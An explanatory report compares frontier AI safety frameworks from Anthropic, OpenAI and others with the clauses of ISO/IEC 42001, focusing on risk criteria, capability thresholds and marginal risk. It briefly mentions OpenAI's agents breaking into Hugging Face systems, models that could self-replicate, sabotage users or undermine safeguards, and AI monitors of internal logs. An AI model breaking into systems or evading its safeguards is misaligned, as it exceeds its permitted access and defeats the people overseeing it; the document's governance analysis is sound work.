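# Frontier AI safety frameworks and the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001

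## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require, and what does a frontier safety framework promise?

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation directs its AI work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. An outside auditor can certify an organisation that meets its requirements. A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, writes for itself and publishes. It describes how the developer will handle severe risks from its most capable models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or sabotaging the work of the people who rely on it.

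A joint committee of ISO and IEC, with members from national standards bodies, drafted ISO/IEC 42001 for any organisation that provides or uses AI, so the same clauses apply to a bank with a chatbot and a laboratory training the largest models. A developer writes a frontier safety framework for its own models and can rewrite it at any time. Both documents address risk from AI and call for assessments, safeguards and named people in charge. A developer might therefore run its framework as a set of processes inside an ISO/IEC 42001 management system, with one set of records and audits for both. Whether that would work depends on what each clause requires and how firmly the framework binds the company that wrote it.

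### What a management system standard is

A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation works, whereas a product standard sets requirements for a product, such as the force of impact a helmet must survive. The best-known management system standards are ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), uses the same structure, clause numbers and core definitions as other such standards, so that a company can run several systems together. At least one AI developer has drawn on this family of standards. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan for securing its future models, which included a council of executives to oversee security programmes on an approach aligned with ISO 27001.

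ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a level of safety for an organisation's products. The organisation writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its models against them, and has its own management accept whatever risk remains. Two developers could set very different criteria and both conform, provided that each applied its criteria and kept the records. Even effectiveness, as the standard defines it, is the extent to which the organisation carries out its own planned activities and achieves its own planned results.

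In ISO/IEC 42001, a sentence with "shall" states a requirement that an auditor checks. Much of the rest consists of notes, which explain or suggest. Clause 4.1, for example, requires an organisation to determine the issues that affect its AI management system. The competitive landscape appears only in a note, as an example of such an issue.

### Clauses 4 to 10

The requirements sit in seven clauses that fill about twelve pages.

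| Clause | Title | What its parts cover |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context of the organization | The organisation's situation (4.1), the people with a stake in its AI (4.2), how far the system extends (4.3) and the duty to set it up (4.4) |
| 5 | Leadership | Top management's own duties (5.1), the AI policy (5.2) and who is responsible for what (5.3) |
| 6 | Planning | Risk criteria (6.1.1), how to assess risks (6.1.2) and treat them (6.1.3), how to assess effects on people and societies (6.1.4), objectives for AI (6.2) and changes to the system (6.3) |
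| 7 | Support | Money, staff and other resources (7.1), skills (7.2), what staff must know about the system (7.3), communication (7.4) and control of documents (7.5) |
| 8 | Operation | Control of day-to-day work (8.1), then carrying out the risk assessments (8.2), the treatment plan (8.3) and the impact assessments (8.4) |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Measuring how well the system works (9.1), internal audits (9.2) and reviews by top management (9.3) |
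| 10 | Improvement | Making the system better over time (10.1) and correcting failures to meet a requirement (10.2) |

Clause 4 requires the organisation to identify what it uses or builds AI for, who has a stake in the result, and which of those people's requirements it will address through its AI management system. The organisation must then define and document the system's scope. The remaining clauses apply only within that scope, so if a company included its commercial products but left out the training of new models, those clauses would not cover the training. Clause 4.1 also requires every organisation to consider whether one specific issue, climate change, is relevant. It does not mention catastrophic risk from AI.

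Clause 5 requires top management, the people who direct the organisation at the highest level, to set an AI policy, make resources available, and assign responsibilities for relevant roles. The policy must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. The organisation must communicate the policy to staff and make it available to interested parties "as appropriate", but does not have to publish it.

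Clause 6.1 contains most of the material that overlaps with frontier safety frameworks. Under 6.1.1, a developer that fears its model could help a novice make a biological weapon needs risk criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable. Under 6.1.2, it must define a risk assessment process that covers the consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, along with the realistic likelihood "where applicable". The developer then determines the level of risk, compares it with the criteria and decides which risks to deal with first. The process must also be designed so that repeated assessments can give consistent, valid and comparable results, which is hard when the tests change with every generation of models.

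Clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment, which means choosing and applying measures that change a risk. The developer in the example might filter the model's answers on dangerous biology and restrict who can use an unfiltered version. It would record these measures in a treatment plan. A designated manager must then approve the plan and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, but the clause sets no limit on how large that risk can be.

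Clause 6.1.4 requires an impact assessment. The organisation must define a process for assessing what the development, provision or use of its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and societies, and the assessment must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Including misuse is important for frontier models because developers don't intend their chatbots to help people make weapons, but they foresee that use, since they test for it.

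Clause 7 covers money and staff, skills, communication, and control of documents. The organisation defines its processes for risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment under 6.1.2 to 6.1.4, and carries them out under 8.2 to 8.4, which have the same titles. Clause 8.1 covers the planning and control of operations in general. Clause 9 requires the organisation to check its own work through monitoring (9.1), internal audits (9.2) and reviews by top management (9.3). Internal audits must be systematic and independent, but the organisation may conduct them itself or hire someone to do so. Clause 10 covers continual improvement (10.1) and the handling of nonconformities (10.2), which are failures to meet a requirement. Corrective action means removing the cause of a nonconformity so that it does not happen again.

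### Annex A and the statement of applicability

Annex A supplements the clauses with a list of 38 reference controls. The standard defines a control as any measure that maintains or changes a risk, so a written policy counts as well as a piece of software. For example, the controls under A.2 concern the AI policy, and control A.3.2 concerns defining and allocating roles. Annex B adds about 25 pages of guidance on implementing the controls.

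Clause 6.1.3 requires an organisation to determine which controls it needs, compare them with the reference controls in Annex A to check that it has omitted nothing necessary, and identify any further controls that the annex lacks. The organisation must then produce a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. It may exclude a reference control if its risk assessment found no need for it. It may also design its own controls or take them from existing sources. A frontier safety framework could be one such source, and this is the main way a developer could bring its framework into the management system.

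### The parts of a frontier safety framework

No standards body has specified what a frontier safety framework must contain. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) found that the frameworks increasingly share a high-level structure but differ in terminology and in how companies apply them. The common parts are a set of severe risks, thresholds for those risks, testing methods, safeguards and deployment rules, and governance and transparency measures. Some frameworks also set conditions under which the company will stop or delay work.

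A frontier safety framework covers a much narrower range of risks than an ISO/IEC 42001 management system. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, which the company describes as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It lists four areas of concern: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in key fields, especially AI research. Anthropic leaves other harms to its usage policy and separate research, but an ISO/IEC 42001 system would have to address any that fell within its scope.

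For each domain, a framework describes one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, an OpenAI announcement of September 2026, explains that a model at this level can, given the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. Unlike a model at the lower "High" level, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards while it is still in development, not just before release.

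To learn whether a model has crossed a threshold, developers test it for the relevant ability. Frameworks differ in how much they specify those tests in advance. Early versions of Anthropic's framework specified some of them, but the current version does not. Anthropic explains that at this stage of AI's development it cannot say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it relies on written arguments about risk, supported by the best evidence available at the time.

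Safeguards, which frameworks often call mitigations, are measures against the misuse, theft or misaligned behaviour of a model. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its safeguards against the weapons risk, including automated classifiers that guard the model's use, access controls that exempt trusted users from those classifiers, payments to outsiders who find ways around the protections, and security controls. Its planned measures against automated research also cover the company's internal work, with logs of all critical AI development activity and AI systems that search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems.

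A pause condition is a circumstance in which a developer says it will stop or delay training, internal use or release. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Anthropic dropped that commitment in its February 2026 rewrite, and its firm promises to delay now depend on its competitors' position.

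The frameworks' governance provisions assign responsibility for applying these commitments. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes decisions jointly with the chief executive. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee provides oversight. Ziosi and colleagues report that Microsoft assigns responsibility to executive officers and Google to an AGI Safety Council. Most of the frameworks they studied also provide for publishing some results, though each company decides how much to disclose.

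### How firm the promises are

The promises in a framework can differ widely in strength, as Anthropic's policy shows. The company commits to publishing a Risk Report, which assesses its safeguards and the dangers from its models, every three to six months. The goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap are weaker. Anthropic says it will openly grade its progress against these public goals, but that they are "not hard commitments". Its recommendations for the whole industry bind the company least. They set out what every frontier developer would have to show for catastrophic risk to stay low, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following them alone.

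Anthropic argues that it should separate its own plans from these recommendations because the overall risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while careless ones continued, it would lose its chance to do safety research and they would set the pace. Even if this reasoning is right, the separation makes the framework harder to compare with a standard, because an auditor can check whether a report appeared on time but would struggle to say whether a company had breached an aspiration.

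Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and Anthropic still describes its own that way. GovAI notes that they have served as a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Where the law requires something different from Anthropic's policy, or more than it covers, the company intends to address those requirements in separate documents.

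### How many frameworks there are, and which versions apply

The number of frameworks grew after May 2024, when governments and companies announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

Anthropic issued the first version of its policy in September 2023, a second in October 2024, two smaller revisions in the spring of 2025, and a complete rewrite, version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. Four more revisions followed within five months, the latest of which, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article of November 12, still linked to that version as the company's policy. More changes may come, since at the end of November Anthropic's chief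 executive, Amodei (2026), listed new voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

OpenAI's framework was also changing during these months. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it. The rewrite came after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after early signs that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both events as evidence of growing risk. OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level under version 2 of the framework, according to *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers'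 forum.

The editions of the Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues compared date from 2025. Anthropic revised its policy often in 2026, so those three frameworks may have changed since then too.

Standards change far more slowly than frameworks. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and IEC's review periods run from three to twelve years. A developer that put its framework inside a management system would therefore be fitting a text that can change several times a year into one that may stay the same for five years. The developer could still revise its processes without waiting for ISO, because the clauses leave the content of those processes to the organisation.

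### The closest earlier comparison

An October 2025 memo by Ziosi and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the closest thing to a comparison of frontier safety frameworks with ISO/IEC 42001. It compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, chosen because they were among the most established, with international standards for risk management. Its 23 authors came from universities, policy institutes and organisations that work on standards, including the AI Standards Hub and the Standards Council of Canada.

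The main standards on the other side of the comparison were ISO 31000, which covers risk management in any field, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. The comparison also used ISO/IEC Guide 51, on how to treat safety in standards, and ISO 14971, on medical devices, where they were useful. It followed the order that risk management standards use, from the overall system to the criteria for judging risk, and then to the identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment of risks.

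The memo found that frameworks contained concrete measures for frontier AI that the general risk management standards do not explicitly address, such as triggers for evaluation and, in some cases, channels for reporting serious incidents. But the frameworks often left out basics such as what the company means by risk and why it set a threshold where it did. The standards had a mature vocabulary and a systematic process, but they were abstract and slow to change. The memo recommends combining the two in future standards for frontier AI.

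The memo mentions ISO/IEC 42001 only briefly. It does not examine the standard in detail, to keep the analysis focused, and explains that management system standards govern how an organisation runs its processes overall, with risk management as one component. That limit was reasonable for the memo's purpose, but it left out the standard for which a developer can obtain a certificate. The findings still apply in part, because notes in clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 refer readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance on managing risk. They apply less well where ISO/IEC 42001 has requirements of its own, such as the statement of applicability. The memo also predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, so its account of that policy is no longer accurate in every respect.

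### Three grades of match

"Compatible" can mean anything from strictly required to merely not prohibited, so comparing a framework with the standard element by element requires a scale, for which three grades are enough.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Required | A clause demands the element. | Anthropic has its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report; clause 6.1.3 demands that designated management approve the residual risk. |
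| Room for it | A clause has a place where the organisation may put the element, but does not demand it. | Classifiers that guard against help with biological weapons can enter the system as an additional control under clause 6.1.3. |
| No counterpart | No clause demands the element or has a place for it. | Anthropic recommends measures for the whole industry; the clauses concern what a single organisation does about its own AI systems. |

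The middle grade needs the most care. An organisation may add any control it considers necessary, so much of a framework could be included in the management system, but a developer could conform to the standard without adding those controls. ISO/IEC's definition of a requirement includes expectations that an organisation states in its own documents. Once a developer writes a safeguard from its framework into the management system as a requirement, failing to apply it is a nonconformity under clause 10.2. The clause does not apply to a safeguard kept in a separate policy outside the system's scope.

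## Can a capability threshold serve as a risk criterion?

Clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires risk criteria that support distinguishing acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, assessing and treating risks, and assessing their impacts. The clause doesn't prescribe a unit or form, so a criterion can be a number or a sentence.

Clause 6.1.2 limits which risk criteria an organisation can use, because the organisation must compare them with a level of risk based on consequences and, where applicable, likelihood. A criterion must therefore be something a level of risk can meet or fail to meet. An organisation that cannot estimate likelihood may leave it out, but its level of risk then reflects only how bad the outcome would be.

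Older safety-critical industries have criteria that fit this procedure easily. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to occur less than once per billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one catastrophe in 114,155 years of flying by a single plane. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites two limits from the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Each limit specifies a harmful outcome and how often it may happen.

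### What current thresholds measure

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on individual models. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

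Anthropic's threshold for automated research currently focuses on AI research. The company would consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also consider it met if AI progress ran at double the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen, or would expect, without significant help from AI. In that case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI development by 9, a year at double pace would multiply it by 81.

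The cybersecurity levels in version 2 of OpenAI's framework also describe what a model can do. A model at the High level removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model at the Critical level can attack well-protected systems without human guidance.

None of these descriptions gives a level of risk. Some include severity, as the comparison with COVID-19 does, but they leave out how many people will attempt an attack, how often they will succeed and how many attempts the safeguards will stop. In Anthropic's newest release, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.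 The two have the same abilities, but the risk from each depends on who can use it and what the safeguards block.

Ziosi and colleagues found this gap across the industry in an October 2025 memo. The frameworks they studied linked their thresholds to risk only implicitly, with little explanation of how a capability translates into likelihood and consequences. It was also unclear whether a given tier meant the same amount of risk in different domains. Anthropic was among the most explicit about how it chose its thresholds, since it had modelled its safety levels loosely on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

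The closest thing to a risk criterion in Anthropic's policy is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, listed beside the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing their models. Because this limits the change in likelihood of a specific outcome, it could serve as a criterion under clause 6.1.1 if the company defined "significantly". Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it.

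### The threshold as the criterion itself

Anthropic does not treat every model past a capability threshold as an unacceptable risk, though another developer could. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' abilities and safety, states that the underlying model has reached the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic still released the model, with biological safeguards on the version for general use.

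The developer could instead adopt a rule that a model past CB-1 is acceptable only with specified safeguards in place. This is close to how existing frameworks work. It is also practical, because the developer does not need to predict how many people will try to build a weapon, and an auditor can check whether the safeguards were running.

A developer that uses a capability threshold as its risk criterion loses the comparison that clause 6.1.2 requires. A classifier that blocks dangerous answers does not change what the underlying model can do, so the model is past the threshold with or without the safeguard. The manager who must approve the residual risk would have a list of protections but no measure of the risk that remains. The criterion would also treat two models past CB-1 alike, even if one were much more capable and needed stronger protection. An auditor might still accept the criterion,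 because developers choose their own, but the developer would struggle to show how it had determined a level of risk.

### The threshold as an indicator of risk

Campos and colleagues at the French organisation SaferAI propose separating the acceptable level of risk from the signs that a model is approaching it. A developer would first set a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. It would then choose key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a set of tasks, and key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. It would set thresholds for these indicators in pairs, so that if the model's score reaches a certain value, the safeguards must reach a corresponding level of effectiveness. In this scheme, a capability threshold is a threshold on a key risk indicator, and the risk tolerance is the risk criterion.

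Suppose, using invented numbers, that people make 20 attempts a year to cause a certain kind of mass harm. Without the model's help, 0.5% succeed, or 0.1 a year. With the model and no safeguards, 2% succeed, or 0.4 a year, so the model adds 0.3 successes a year. The developer's criterion allows the model to add no more than 0.01 a year, or one success in a hundred years.

| Share of the addition that safeguards remove (invented) | Added successes per year that remain | Meets the criterion of 0.01? | Is the model past the capability threshold? |
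|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| 95% | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 97% | 0.009 | Yes | Yes |

The developer can use the criterion, but not the capability threshold, to judge which safeguards are good enough, because the threshold gives the same result in every row. To bring 0.3 down to 0.01, the safeguards must remove at least 96.7% of the addition, and that figure becomes the threshold for the key control indicator. In Campos and colleagues' scheme, any two of the tolerance, the capability and the safeguards determine the third. They observe that few safeguards exist against the most serious AI risks, so in practice a developer often has to limit the model's capabilities to stay within its tolerance.

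This approach fits clauses 6.1.1 and 6.1.2 well and keeps the capability threshold as a practical tool, but it requires numbers that are hard to obtain. The developer would break each route to harm into steps and ask experts to estimate the probability of each step, using test results as evidence. For instance, a structured survey could establish which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points.

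Small errors in these estimates can change whether the risk falls within the limit. If the true success rate with the unprotected model were 4% instead of 2%, the model would add 0.7 successes a year, and safeguards that removed 97% of those would leave 0.021, twice the limit. The result also depends on conditions outside the model. If the number of attempts rose from 20 to 40 while the model stayed the same, the safeguards would need to remove 98.3% of the added successes.

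Campos and colleagues reported in 2025 that no AI developer explicitly set a risk tolerance of this kind. Companies instead set one implicitly by deciding which safeguards were sufficient, and outsiders could rarely tell what it was. They argue that regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves that decision to the organisation.

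### The baseline for the criterion

The criterion in the example limits marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds beyond a baseline. Even with the better safeguards, the total risk would be 0.109 successes a year, more than ten times the limit, because 0.1 would happen without the model.

Marginal risk is a reasonable basis for a criterion, since a developer should not be held responsible for harm that would happen anyway. Transport regulators in Europe apply a related principle, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. But developers measure marginal risk against different baselines. *Open Problems*, the 2026 paper by Ziosi and colleagues, lists human performance, earlier states of the world, the developer's previous model and competitors' models. The paper warns that a moving baseline can create a "boiling frog" effect, in which total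 risk keeps growing while each step looks small.

Suppose, in the invented example, that a competitor releases an unprotected model that raises the success rate to 1.9%. The first developer's model then adds only 0.02 successes a year compared with the competitor's, and safeguards that remove 60% of the addition leave 0.008, which meets the criterion. But the total has risen from 0.1 successes a year to about 0.39. The same thing can happen within one company. Ten successive models that each add 0.009 successes a year over the last would all meet the criterion, but together they would add 0.09.

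No clause of ISO/IEC 42001 fixes a baseline, so the standard permits any kind of marginal criterion. The best argument for a fixed baseline comes from clause 6.1.2, which requires a risk assessment process designed to give comparable results when repeated. Results are hard to compare across years if each assessment uses that year's competitors as the baseline.

Anthropic uses a fixed baseline for CB-2. It defines the specialist's help as what a team would need in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. When deciding whether to proceed, the company may also rely partly on its own small share of an industry-wide risk that it judges to be high. Its Risk Report must then compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their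 marginal contribution is limited.

### The threshold as a trigger for reassessment

Clause 8.2 requires an organisation to assess its risks at planned intervals and whenever a significant change is proposed or occurs. A developer could define crossing a capability threshold as a significant change. The threshold would then determine only when the developer must reassess the risk, and a separate criterion would determine whether the risk was acceptable.

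Anthropic has used a threshold this way before. In October 2024 it turned its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, into a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, rather than automatically requiring those safeguards. The company made this change because it had decided that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify them.

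A capability threshold can be a useful trigger for reassessment even when the risk turns out to be low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automated research, which it calls an "early warning threshold". These two findings would conflict if the threshold were the risk criterion, but they are consistent if crossing it only gives the company reason to reassess.

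Using a capability threshold to trigger a risk reassessment requires less from a developer than the other possible uses. The developer doesn't have to estimate how many attackers exist, and the threshold can be described in words rather than numbers. This use also constrains the developer least, because a company that reassessed the risk on time would conform to clause 8.2 whatever it decided afterwards. The developer would still need a separate risk criterion to meet clause 6.1.1.

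A threshold can also miss changes between tiers, since a model may become much more capable after CB-1 without reaching CB-2. Anthropic's policy partly covers this gap by requiring a new risk analysis when the company publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A developer using clause 8.2 would need a similar rule, or short planned intervals between risk assessments, as well as the thresholds.

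### A threshold met by forecast

In November 2026 Anthropic announced, based on a forecast, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The announcement appeared in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10 for its planned sale of shares. According to Zinner, the company wrote that its conclusion was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, stated that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

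Both statements can be true, because the system card was about a single model and the filing was about the direction of the company's research. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect".

The evidence was close to the threshold. On September 22, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. Six weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment drew on more than eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff.

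Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement as a growth rate 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, which bears on the threshold's last condition.

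People who read this evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not yet" for the earlier date of July 15, although METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's private report.

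Part of the difficulty is the threshold itself, which Anthropic revised in April and again in July 2026, and which it concedes "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement. Even a precise measurement of the pace of progress would therefore not establish how likely a catastrophe is.

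ISO/IEC 42001 allows a company to act on a forecast. Risk assessment deals with events that have not happened yet, and clause 8.2 applies to proposed changes as well as actual ones. A company that waits for observations may act too late. Zinner points out that by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is already complete. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only afterwards.

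The requirement that the process be able to give consistent, valid and comparable results is harder to meet. A developer would have to record which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected and by when, and how it made the forecast. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify the models, the amount or the date. METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models because the company redacted them, along with most of the other evidence that METR found most informative. An auditor with confidential access might find all of this in the company's records, so its absence from the public documents does not prove a nonconformity.

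This threshold concerns the pace of the company's internal research, so it would also matter whether the management system's scope includes that research. If it does, the developer could easily use the forecast as a trigger for a risk assessment under clause 8.2. To use the forecast as a risk criterion, the developer would also have to estimate the harm expected from that pace of progress.

### Numbers or words

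There are good reasons to express thresholds in words rather than numbers. Aviation regulators can draw on a long record of flights and equipment failures, whereas AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes and must consider attackers who adapt to their defences. General-purpose models also lack the single, well-defined use that engineers in other industries base their limits on. A figure such as 0.009 can therefore look far more certain than it is.

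In 2024, Anthropic stopped committing to particular tests in advance for practical reasons. It explained that such tests could miss new risks or trigger warnings too early, and that its most accurate tests changed often. Qualitative tiers also have an established precedent in biosafety levels, which sort laboratories by the precautions they take and inspired Anthropic's early framework.

The first argument against using a capability threshold as a risk criterion is that its wording leaves room for interpretation. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The same problem arose with its own reports. In a May 2026 review of the company's February Risk Report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the argument rested on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the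 overall level of risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Campos and colleagues raise the longer-term concern that, without a defined tolerance, risk can keep rising as capabilities grow and safeguards become less adequate, even if no single decision breaks a rule.

Ziosi and colleagues note in *Open Problems* that capability thresholds also leave out harms that performance tests do not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. This matters less for a framework that covers only catastrophes. A developer whose ISO/IEC 42001 system covers more than catastrophes would need other criteria for those harms.

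A partly numerical criterion can still avoid the worst of these problems. As an interim measure, Campos and colleagues suggest describing the harm in words and setting a limit on its probability, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

A scale made entirely of words could also work under clause 6.1.1. Anthropic already uses one. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) rates some kinds of harm "low" and some kinds of misalignment "very unlikely". According to the report, the company raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain of its models' behaviour. To use such a scale as a criterion, the company would have to define each word well enough for different assessors to apply it in the same way, and state the point on the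 scale at which it would no longer accept the risk.

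## Do tests for dangerous capabilities satisfy the clauses on risk and impact assessment?

Once a developer has written its risk criteria, clause 6.1.2 requires it to identify risks, analyse how severe and how likely each one is, and evaluate the results against the criteria. Frontier safety frameworks concentrate on testing models for dangerous capabilities, which is only one part of the analysis.

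AI developers and ISO use the word "evaluation" differently, and Ziosi and colleagues point out in their 2025 memo that readers can easily confuse the two meanings. Developers use it for a test of a model, such as a set of hacking tasks. In ISO's vocabulary, risk evaluation means comparing an analysed risk with the risk criteria to decide whether it is acceptable. A developer could therefore run hundreds of model evaluations without carrying out a risk evaluation.

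### Identifying risks

Clause 6.1.2 requires the organisation to identify risks that help or hinder the AI objectives it sets under clause 6.2. Clause 6.1.1 also requires it to consider the system's field of application and intended use, the organisation's context, and the needs of interested parties. An interested party is anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it, or believe that it affects them, so a frontier developer could include governments and people who never use its models.

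Annex C lists possible objectives, including fairness, privacy, maintainability and safety. Safety means that a system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment, so a developer with this objective has to look for ways its models could help kill people. If a developer has only fairness and privacy objectives, it could leave weapons out of its risk assessment, although the impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 would still cover them as foreseeable misuse.

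Ziosi and colleagues found that frontier AI safety frameworks name a few catastrophic risks but rarely describe how the company found them, whereas risk management standards describe how to find risks without naming any. Several frameworks call their assessments "holistic" without explaining the term. Meta's framework comes closer to a search for risks, since it uses threat modelling (working out how particular people might use a model to cause a catastrophe) and workshops with outside experts to look for new ones.

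Some developers do explain how they choose what goes on the list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability most closely if the risk from it meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
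- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent or repair it.

Three areas met these criteria in version 2: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The second criterion fits clause 6.1.2 poorly, because it can keep even a large risk off the main list for lack of a good test. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons on a secondary list of "Research Categories", along with a model's ability to replicate itself or undermine its safeguards. It studies these areas and plans responses to them. But clause 6.1.2 does not require a risk to be measurable, so a developer would have to record and analyse such a risk even without a test for it.

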